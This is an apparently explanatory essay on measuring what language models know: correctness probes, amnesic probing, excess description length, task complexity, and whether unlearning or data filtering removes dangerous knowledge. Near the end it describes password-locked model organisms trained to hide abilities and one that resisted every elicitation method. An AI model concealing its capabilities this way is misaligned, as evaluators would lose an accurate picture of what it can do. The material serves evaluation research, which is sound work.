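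| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

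By this definition Gemma fully knows the answer, although it would usually say "BMW". The definition uses only the order of the scores. The probe gave "Volvo" an 8% chance of being correct, so encoding the fact that it is correct would take 3.6 bits with the probe's probabilities, compared with 1 bit if the chance were set at 50%. A measure in bits could therefore give a much less favourable result than $K$ unless someone rescaled the probe's probabilities first.

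The probe scored higher than the best external function for every model and every type of question. Its score was 40% higher on average (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies a lot between models of similar size.

Repeated sampling recovered little of it. For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The models' ordinary answers, built from the most probable token at each step, were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sample the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates wherever it was missing raised it further, to 32.0%. This last gain of about eight points came from questions where the probe would have chosen the right answer but the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

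That last figure depends on someone supplying the answer. Recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and a model's ability to recognise the right name doesn't help a user who doesn't already have it as a candidate. Still, we ordinarily say that a person who can reliably pick out the right name knows something, even if they can't recall it.

### Whether the probe adds knowledge of its own

The comparison isn't quite even, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external functions weren't. The probe might have learned facts from those questions, or clues that go with correct answers.

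Gekhman and colleagues largely rule out the first possibility. They removed test questions from the probe's training set. For relations between two people, such as marriage, they also made sure that no one who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Learning who one author married doesn't help a probe guess who another married, so the facts must come from the model.

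Clues are harder to exclude. A probe could learn to detect that the model is recalling something, whether or not what it recalls is true. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a model's hidden states mostly reflect this kind of recall, and false answers based on strong associations come from nearly the same internal process as true ones. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the risk by training the probe on one right and one wrong answer to the same question, mostly with questions the model had answered correctly. Detecting that the model is familiar with a subject doesn't help the probe choose between two answers about it.

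Another control is to train the same kind of probe on a different model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used activations from the question alone to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on other models' activations generally did about as well as probes on the model's own. But the models succeeded or failed together on roughly 80% of factual questions, so a probe could do well by detecting which questions are hard for all of them. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes on the model's own activations did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

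This suggests that much of what a correctness probe detects is about the question rather than the particular model. But the result doesn't transfer directly to *Inside-Out*, because whether Volvo makes the B58 is a fact about the world. A probe on a second model might succeed because that model has stored the fact too.

### Whether the information was already in the output

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most hidden knowledge isn't very hidden. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model said "yes" every time, though only half of the conclusions followed. A linear probe, tested on forms of argument it hadn't trained on, scored a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time.

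The model's output probabilities already contained most of this information. The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" was larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89% of the time. But "yes" always scored higher, so the model always answered "yes". Requiring a larger gap before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

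We can convert these accuracies to bits by giving each chosen answer a probability equal to the method's accuracy. The model's original answers then provide 0 bits of information per question, the corrected answers about 0.30, and the probe, with an accuracy of 90%, about 0.52. An evaluator who read only the original answers would conclude that the model had no information about validity, even though adjusting one number recovers more than half of the information the probe could use.

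In models with four and eight billion weights, the probe ranked conclusions correctly only about one percentage point more often than the output scores did. The probe also relied partly on how plausible a conclusion sounded, since it still ranked conclusions correctly 82% of the time without the premises. Removing the premises brought its accuracy close to chance only when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one but swapped the roles of two things.

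Villuri and colleagues say that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their evidence supports this for their logic task, but a badly placed threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ depends only on how a function ranks the answers, and moving a threshold doesn't change the ranking. The third external function in *Inside-Out*, the probability of judging an answer correct, comes from the same kind of difference between two output scores. The logic task, checking an argument with the premises in view, is also very different from remembering who published an obscure record.

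Their warning about clues in the text applies more widely. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The candidate answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which leave less room for such clues.

Reasoning first also lets models state some facts that they otherwise fail to state. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually complete it given the preceding passage, and as known only if the model usually answered each of four differently worded questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the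 facts that were encoded but not directly known.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used the same four types of question as *Inside-Out* with newer models. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that did not appear in up to 100 samples without reasoning. Even meaningless reasoning helped. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on these questions rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. The filler contains no facts, so the extra correct answers must have come from the weights.

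These results make it more plausible that the probe in *Inside-Out* was reading real stored facts, since models can often state such facts in the right context. Calderon and colleagues also suggest that "hidden" knowledge, which seems accessible only through a model's internals, may be something the model can state if prompted differently.

### Removing information and watching the output

None of this shows that the model uses what the probe reads. To test that, researchers change the information inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. The best-known early method is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes how it would work for grammar:

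1. The researcher checks that a probe can read grammatical information from the model.
2. The researcher removes that information and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting the next word.
3. The researcher removes the same amount of random information, to make sure that this does less damage.
4. The researcher puts the grammatical information back and checks that performance recovers.

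The simplest way to remove information is to delete the direction that a linear probe reads. If $h$ is the representation and $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the altered representation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w.$$

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that an edit can make a probe fail without removing the information the probe was reading. Suppose a representation stores the same value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$. The original probe fails, but a newly trained one can read the second copy perfectly, and so can the rest of the model. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model never used $y$.

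Jiang found this problem in real networks. When Jiang deleted a probe's direction, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang therefore kept training probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe could beat chance, then compared the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions.

The stricter test revealed a clear case of a model using decodable information. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba, a small pretrained language model, to read a string of binary digits and report at each position whether the number of ones so far was odd. Deleting a single probe direction reduced its accuracy by only 0.02%, but deleting the full set of directions eliminated almost all of it. We should expect a large effect here, because the decoded property is the answer the model has to give. The example is more useful as a warning about earlier studies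 that found no effect after deleting one direction. Even the stricter test removes only what linear probes can read, so a copy of the information in some other form could survive.

The clearest example of information that a model didn't use comes from vision. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a network to count the objects in an image. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. If copying some activations from a run on a two-object image into a run on a one-object image changes the network's answer from 1 to 2, the network must be using something in those activations.

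In the final layers, a linear probe on one object's part of the representation predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy, but copying that part into another run didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, yet copying the same part could change the answer. A researcher who relied on the probe would have looked for the count in the wrong layers.

Evidence of unused information in language models is less clear. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a probe predicted with 66% accuracy whether models' answers were correct, but always predicting the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Removing the information the probe used changed only 1.5% of the answers, or 5.5% under a looser procedure, but the probe had found so little information that removing it was unlikely to have a large effect.

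A single probe can also pick up a mixture of information that the model uses and information that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects whether Gemma-2-9B is processing a true or a false statement. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of separate features, and ranked the features first by how closely they matched the probe's direction and then by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

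Removing 16 of the shared features changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. In a stricter test, the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and removed 28 of each kind on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones, so the probe-only features had some effect on the model's answers.

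A property that has no effect on one task may still affect another. People don't use their knowledge of capital cities when they add up a bill. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends that researchers link decoded information to later internal states or behaviour. For a claim about knowledge, that behaviour has to include tasks where the information would help.

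### What counts as knowing

Whether a model must use information to know it depends on what knowing means. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, apply several philosophical definitions to language models. The simplest treats knowledge as true belief, but requires each belief to fit with the model's other beliefs. They asked Llama-3-8B about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't. Its statements about eggs imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by this strict standard the model doesn't know that they are. It passes a looser test that requires only mostly correct predictions about related matters, because nearly all mammals give birth to live young.

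Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a model's internal state is like a belief to the extent that it is accurate, coherent with other such states, uniform across topics, and used. A state is used if the model internally distinguishes true from false claims and this distinction helps determine its output. A probe's accuracy is relevant only to the first condition.

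Others treat knowledge as a reliable disposition to behave in certain ways. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes asking a model about the same case with many different prompts and checking whether a single hidden number can predict all the responses. If it can, describing the model as having a belief helps predict what it will do. Calderon and colleagues apply a similar standard by requiring correct answers to all four wordings of a question.

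The usable-information account sets the weakest requirements for knowledge. Hewitt's thesis is that a system knows whatever it makes easier to predict, and this doesn't require the system to act on the information. Villuri and colleagues adopt a version of this thesis for language models. They say a model knows a property to the degree that a linear observer can predict the property from the model's activations, and expresses it to the degree that an observer can predict it from the model's answer.

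These accounts differ on whether Gemma knows who manufactured the Volvo bus. On the usable-information account it does, because a linear probe ranks both correct names first, but on a dispositional account it doesn't, because it would usually answer "BMW". On Herrmann and Levinstein's account, the answer depends partly on whether Gemma ever uses the information the probe reads, which *Inside-Out* didn't test.

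Excess description length doesn't settle the question either. It measures, in bits, how much better a model has become at predicting a set of labels. Donoway and colleagues don't present it as a measure of semantic knowledge, and they don't make the further argument needed to call that improvement knowledge.

Usable information overstates what the model itself knows. By this measure, the final-layer activations in Huang and Chang's network would count as knowledge of the total, even though nothing in the network depended on them.

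### An experiment that could decide

It is especially hard to test whether a model uses hidden knowledge. Such tests normally remove the information and check whether the model's answers get worse, but here the model already fails to give the right answer. An experiment would have to look for the fact's effects on other questions, such as whether the maker of the Volvo B58 is Swedish or German.

The experiment could start with the facts that a probe ranks perfectly and the model never states:

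1. Researchers write related questions whose answers depend on each fact, and check that simple clues in the wording don't give them away.
2. They replace the model's internal information about the fact with information pointing to a different answer, such as a German manufacturer, and leave the prompt unchanged.
3. In a separate run, they remove the information completely, and train a new probe to confirm that it has gone.
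4. They make random changes of the same size for comparison.

If the model knows the fact, it should do better than chance on the related questions before the information is changed. Replacing the information should move its answers towards those that fit the new manufacturer, and removing it should reduce its accuracy to chance. If the fact is only decodable, both changes should affect the probe's scores but not the related answers.

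The first result would be strong evidence of knowledge on every account that requires use or a reliable disposition. The second would be weaker evidence against knowledge, because the researchers might have chosen the wrong questions or missed another copy of the information. They could reduce that doubt by first running the experiment on facts the model states correctly, where the same changes should alter its answers.

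## Whether bits can tell a hidden capability from a missing one

Gemma may have the maker of the Volvo bus stored even though it usually outputs "BMW", and evaluators face the same uncertainty about whole skills. When a model fails a multiplication test, its answers alone may not show whether it lacks the skill or has it but isn't using it. One proposal is to train the model on the task and count the bits it takes in before it succeeds. If it needs only a few, it must already have had most of what the task requires, but if it needs a great many, the training probably taught the skill.

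Two candidates might score zero on a Portuguese exam because they both answer in English. One grew up in Lisbon and only needs to know which language the examiner wants. Picking one language out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a 10-bit message would greatly improve this candidate's score. It would do little for the other candidate, who has never studied Portuguese, because no 10-bit message could supply the vocabulary and grammar.

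### How few weights training has to change

Letting training change only a few parameters limits the information it can add. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap to full fine-tuning, but closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, 10,000 hold at most 160,000 bits, and all the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model hold at most 128 billion bits.

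The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grew. This pattern held across several kinds of task and several model families, including models that reason before answering. The parameter counts are upper limits on what the tasks need, since a better choice of parameters might close the same share of the gap with fewer. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed at most half the gap, and typically less.

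In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer numbers, each of which controls a fixed random pattern of changes across the whole network. Thirteen of these numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The model was a version of Qwen2.5 with about seven billion weights, and the task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce a worked solution token by token.

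| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training does worse because a worked solution contains many bits about wording and layout, which the model has to store along with the useful part. A reward for a right answer carries at most 1 bit, but that bit is about the task. Their training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, while the 13 numbers can hold only 208. The number of bits the skill took therefore depends on whether one counts the bits supplied or the bits stored.

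The size of the improvement is less certain, because Morris and colleagues also list a score of 88.2% for the same model before training, taken from another study. Part of the rise from 76% may therefore come from the answer format or the scoring method. But the result doesn't depend on GSM8K alone. Training 13 numbers raised the average across six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights.

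One proposed explanation is that the model already stores the necessary knowledge and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. If that is the reason, the difference reflects what the two models had already learned, but differences in their design could also explain it.

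### Excess description length

The number of trained weights limits how much information training can add, but it doesn't measure how much it did add. Excess description length, or EDL, is an attempt to measure that. Donoway and colleagues start from the online code, in which the model predicts each training label before it trains on it, and subtract the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new labels:

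$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)} \;-\; n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights after training on the first $i-1$ examples, $\theta^*$ are the final weights, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits the final model needs to encode a label it wasn't trained on.

For the eight-label sequence, EDL is the 2.7 bits left over for the model, if the finished model predicts new labels as well as it does the old ones. For the slower learner, EDL is 5.1 bits. A learner that guesses on the first label and gives every later one a probability of 0.95 has an online code of 1.5 bits and an EDL of only 0.9 bits.

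Subtracting the bits for new labels, rather than the training labels, removes what the model has only memorised. Suppose the first learner ends up giving its training labels a probability of 0.95 but new labels only 0.8. Eight new labels then take 2.6 bits, and the EDL drops from 2.7 to 0.7 bits.

An evaluator can compute EDL from a log of the training losses and a set of test questions. Only losses from the first pass through the data count towards the sum, though further passes can raise EDL by improving the final model. On average, EDL can be negative only if training makes the model worse at predicting new examples, which can happen if it trains for too long and overfits.

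A low EDL is ambiguous unless we also know how much performance changed. EDL is close to zero both for a model that could already do the task openly, because it had little left to learn, and for a model that learned nothing, because its loss on new labels never fell. Donoway and colleagues therefore compare EDL with the improvement in performance, where a relatively small EDL suggests elicitation and a relatively large one suggests teaching.

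### Random labels, single examples and answer formats

Donoway and colleagues use simplified models of learning to show what EDL measures. In the simplest, the labels are random. With $k$ equally likely labels, each one takes $\log_2 k$ bits to encode during training, and new ones still take $\log_2 k$ bits each afterwards, so the EDL is zero.

This assumes that the learner's initial probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose a model starts out 90% sure of "yes" on every question, but the answers are random and half are "yes". It needs an average of 1.74 bits per label, while a calibrated model would need 1. Training that only makes the model less confident adds 0.74 bits of EDL per label until the overconfidence is corrected, although there was nothing to learn about the questions. An overconfident model can therefore appear to gain knowledge when measured by EDL, just as it can appear ignorant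 when measured by log loss.

In another model, a single example identifies which of many rules applies. Suppose a learner is considering 1,024 equally likely rules, each predicting a different answer to some question. The right answer takes 10 bits to encode, and seeing it leaves only one rule. If the question has two possible answers and half the rules predict each, the answer takes 1 bit and leaves 512 rules.

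Donoway and colleagues should be clearer about this. Their formal result assumes that only one rule fits the example and that the rules are spread evenly over the possible labels, which requires as many labels as rules. They also suggest that a label with little entropy can carry a lot of information about the rule, but mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. A very surprising yes-or-no label can take 10 bits to encode, but a yes-or-no label can't provide more than 1 bit on average.

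Their main point, that a few bits can produce a large improvement when an ability is latent, still holds. Choosing among 1,024 rules takes 10 bits, but if the right rule saves 1 bit on each later question, it saves 1,000 bits over 1,000 questions. Ten bits are enough because they only select a rule the learner already had.

Teaching a missing skill looks different from eliciting a hidden one because the learner has to see an example of each part. Suppose a task involves $K$ separate concepts, each question tests one at random, and knowing a concept saves $\Delta$ bits on a question about it. Suppose also that one example is enough to learn a concept.

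1. After $n$ examples, the learner has met about $K(1-e^{-n/K})$ of the concepts, and each took an extra $\Delta$ bits when it first appeared.
2. The finished model still lacks a share $e^{-n/K}$ of the concepts, so $n$ new labels would take an extra $n\,e^{-n/K}\,\Delta$ bits.
3. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives

$$\mathrm{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

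With 100 concepts worth 1 bit each, EDL approaches 100 bits. EDL per example rises until there are about 1.8 examples for each concept and then falls, because later examples mostly repeat what the model knows. If the model already knows all 100 concepts and needs only 1 bit to find out that they apply, EDL per example falls from the start.

The format of the answers can disguise this difference. A model may have to learn to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12", which takes only a few examples. The last row of the table adds 5 bits for learning a format to the EDL of the learner that has to be taught. All figures are EDL per example, in bits:

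| Learner | 10 examples | 50 | 100 | 180 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already knows the concepts | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Has to learn the concepts | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Has to learn the concepts and the format | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

An evaluator who stopped at 50 examples would see the last row falling and might conclude that the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer's tokens, or teaching the model the format beforehand.

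EDL also depends on which questions the evaluator uses. A rule that saves 3 bits on one question in 100 saves an average of 0.03 bits per question. A narrow skill can therefore have almost no effect on the EDL for a broad test, whether the skill was latent or new.

### Tests of EDL on language models

*Bits That Count* applied EDL to real models on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. Donoway and colleagues report that the main experiments used Llama 3 models with one to eight billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a one-billion-weight model called TinyStories, after a collection of simple children's stories. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

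As predicted, EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew for skills the researchers judged a model already had, and rose at first for skills they judged it had to learn. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero, so training effort alone doesn't produce a high value.

These results don't establish which skills the models already had. A pre-teaching experiment addressed this by having the researchers add the skill themselves. They taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, before measuring EDL on the target task. This reduced the information the model needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the shape typical of teaching to the shape typical of elicitation. Because the target task was the same in both conditions, the change must have come from what the model had learned beforehand. This is the best evidence that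 EDL responds to prior knowledge and not just to task difficulty.

The experiments also compared EDL with the number of weights that training could change. Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaving the rest unchanged. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning when they had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight to elicit a skill, or more than about 1 bit per trained weight to teach one. For an adapter with 100,000 weights, those thresholds are about 1,000 to 10,000 bits for eliciting a skill and about 100,000 bits for teaching one.

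The threshold for teaching is of the same order as the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li found for stored facts, which makes sense if teaching stores new material. The threshold for elicitation is harder to explain, because an adapter of the same size can evidently hold much more. Perhaps the model runs out of things to learn. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason for both thresholds open, so the thresholds are not yet a safe way to classify an unfamiliar task.

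### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the same contrast with task complexity, the length $C(T_\delta)$ of the shortest program that reaches score $\delta$ on task $T$. If the program may also use a model with weights $\theta$, and those weights don't count towards its length, the result is the conditional complexity, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference between them:

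$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

A program that solves school mathematics problems without a language model would presumably have to be very long, because it would need code for interpreting English and planning a calculation. A program that can call a good model might need only a short prompt.

Among the best programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found, the shortest used prompts. Medium-length programs contained training examples, which the model had compressed with an online code, and the longest used new weights for an adapter.

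Before any adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A 4,358-bit program, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard 100-point measure of English-to-French translation. On instruction following, every model reached its best score with a program of a little over ten million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

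They also compared models at different stages of training. The best program they found for Olmo3-7B with random weights solved 1.1% of the mathematics problems. After pretraining on text, the best score was 67.6%, but reaching it required a program of about five million bits. After post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, programs longer than about 10,000 bits did little better than programs of that length. Post-training therefore shortened the necessary program by a factor of several hundred, and by a much larger factor for SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights.

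Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of both models had included the training questions for these two tests in post-training. Post-training may therefore have taught some of the skill, as well as making what pretraining had taught easier to reach. The low figure afterwards shows that the skill is easy to reach in the finished model, but not which stage taught it.

### Why a cheap ability may still be new

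A model can learn something new from very few bits if what it learns is simple. Suppose someone invents a six-digit code and trains a model to give it when asked. The code takes about 20 bits, and the model goes from never answering correctly to always doing so, even though the code was not latent in the model before training. Similarly, a model that knows nine steps of a ten-step procedure can learn the missing essential step from few bits if that step is short, even though it lacked the step before.

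A small number of bits is evidence of a latent ability only if the task would take many bits without the model. The definition of $I(T_\delta;\theta)$ accounts for this by starting from $C(T_\delta)$, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't estimate that term, so they can't calculate the difference. Their results with random-weight models are a reasonable substitute. If no program they tried could get such a model past 1.1%, the mathematics problems are not simple enough to teach in a few thousand bits.

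A model can also get outside help while it is answering. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its responses by asking a more capable one yes-or-no questions. With 10 or fewer answers, each carrying at most 1 bit, it recovered 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. Ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, which may be enough to find a mistake or choose the right approach. The small model must have been able to use the answers, but the judgement it lacked came from the stronger model.

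The small model gets new hints for each response, whereas EDL concerns training that carries over to new questions, so this isn't a direct counterexample to EDL. But it shows that an evaluator has to count bits of help over the whole test. At 10 bits per question, the help on a 1,000-question test could total 10,000 bits.

### Why an expensive ability may still be hidden

A high figure is weaker evidence than a low one, because it may only mean that nobody has found a method that needs fewer bits. The three learners with EDLs of 0.9, 2.7 and 5.1 bits could be the same model trained at different learning rates. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence on the training algorithm as a feature, since some algorithms extract information more efficiently, and they advise keeping the algorithm fixed when comparing models. But a learning rate that suits one model may not suit another. Severalfold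 differences are therefore hard to interpret, though differences of a hundredfold or more are much less likely to come from the settings alone.

The type of training matters too. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. Someone who had tried only supervised training would have badly overestimated how much the model had to learn. EDL applies only to supervised training so far, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning will take further work.

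Published figures for task complexity are upper limits and may be far too high. The 50-billion-bit program for SmolLM3 on GSM8K was about as long as a complete new copy of the model, whose three billion weights take up 48 billion bits at 16 bits each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate that the GSM8K training data take up about 30 million bits. If training on those data could produce an equally good model, the true complexity would be less than a thousandth of the published figure.

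A similar gap may exist between what a training log measures and what the weights store, because the theorem by Yang and colleagues gives only an upper limit on the weights' description length.

A model can even absorb bits while getting worse at the task. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked examples of reasoning was enough to bring out substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5. The 1.5- and 7-billion-weight versions gained little or got worse, although their loss on held-out examples fell. The smaller models evidently got better at predicting the text of the reasoning without getting much better at solving the problems. EDL would count that improvement in prediction.

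A short program may also be hard to find. A safe's six-digit combination takes 20 bits to write down, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the bits in the finished program, not the data and computation they used to find it. An ability could therefore have a very low conditional complexity and still be out of reach for anyone without good examples or a lot of computing power.

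### Tests in which researchers know the answer

The best way to check a method for detecting hidden abilities is to use it on models whose abilities are known. Researchers have built such models by training them to hide an ability that they demonstrably have. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability completely. Fine-tuning on demonstrations of one hidden ability could also restore others. When researchers had no demonstrations but could score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning often restored the ability too.

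These results fit the idea that eliciting a latent ability takes few bits. Three worked solutions of 300 tokens each, at 1 bit per token, would come to 900 bits. But the paper warns that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, and people may be unable to write them if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of human experts.

Hofstätter and colleagues later found harder cases when they compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering (changing a model's internal activations while it runs). On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability but steering didn't. On a programming task, the researchers used models they had built to be more resistant, and only fine-tuning worked, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have reported that these models couldn't program.

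*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that resisted every elicitation method in the study. It is hard to build such a model without destroying the ability it is meant to hide, which would make it useless for testing elicitation. This model's written reasoning contained evidence of the solution that its answers withheld. The paper doesn't claim that the model would resist every method, but it gives a clear example of an ability that was present and still hard to elicit.

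Researchers have also built a model that they know lacks certain abilities. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model with five billion weights on 88 billion tokens of text, after removing material above the level of American elementary school. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text. Their filter wasn't perfect, but when they tested it on 6,000 passages of more advanced text from another source, only three of the passages it let through contained ideas that were too advanced.

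On eighth-grade mathematics problems, the restricted model solved fewer than half as many as the unrestricted model, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Li and colleagues then gave both models supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Both improved on elementary material, but on more advanced problems the unrestricted model improved considerably and the restricted model only a little. Adding harder questions to the elementary ones used in reinforcement learning made no difference for the restricted model.

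This is what we would expect if modest training can bring out existing abilities but can't easily supply missing ones. The division wasn't sharp, though, because larger versions of the restricted model did somewhat better on sixth- and seventh-grade problems, which partly rely on elementary arithmetic. The experiment also shows why EDL isn't enough by itself. A model that hardly improves on advanced problems has probably absorbed few generalizable bits about them, so its EDL could be low because the ability is missing and the training failed to teach it.

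No one appears to have measured EDL or task complexity on any of these models. The tests of hidden abilities compared methods by how much performance they restored. Li and colleagues used bits to measure how well their models predicted texts of increasing difficulty, but not how much information the models would need to learn the advanced material. The pre-teaching experiment in *Bits That Count* comes closest, since the researchers knew they had added a skill. But they hadn't trained the model to conceal it, and concealment might change the number of bits needed to learn the skill.

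A proper test would compare three models of the same size and design: one that shows an ability openly, one that hides it, and one that never learned it. Researchers would train each on the same task with several algorithms, check that shuffled labels give an EDL near zero, and record the bits each model needs to reach a given score. The measure would pass if the hiding model always needed far fewer bits than the one that never learned the ability. If a model that resists elicitation needed just as many, an evaluator could not tell from a high bit count whether the ability was there.

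## Whether these measures can show that dangerous knowledge is absent

An evaluator who searches a model for dangerous knowledge and finds none has to decide how much that proves. Developers have two main ways to keep such knowledge out of a model. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, while data filtering removes the relevant text before training. Both matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and retrain them.

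### What near-chance accuracy shows

Researchers often test both methods on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option questions written by experts in fields including biology and cybersecurity. The questions are proxies because they cover facts that are harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that the biology questions don't directly measure whether a model could help with an attack, which may also take skills such as interpreting images and using tools.

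On the biology questions, random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. Even so, when they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology texts, the models' scores often went up. The false texts could not have taught the models the correct answers, so the models had probably become better at guessing.

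A score of 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test doesn't prove that a model's answers contain no information about the correct ones. Suppose a model picks the right option on a quarter of the questions and the option after it on the rest. Its accuracy is what guessing would give, but someone who noticed the pattern could be right 75% of the time by choosing the option before the model's answer. If each option is correct equally often, the model's answers provide, on average, 1.19 of the 2 bits needed to identify the correct option.

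Retraining is a more practical test. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods. They gave 11 of the resulting Llama-3.1-8B models the same modest amount of retraining and measured how much accuracy on WMDP came back. The table lists three of the methods. RMU and Adaptive-RMU scramble a model's internal activations on the unwanted topic, while gradient ascent trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly.

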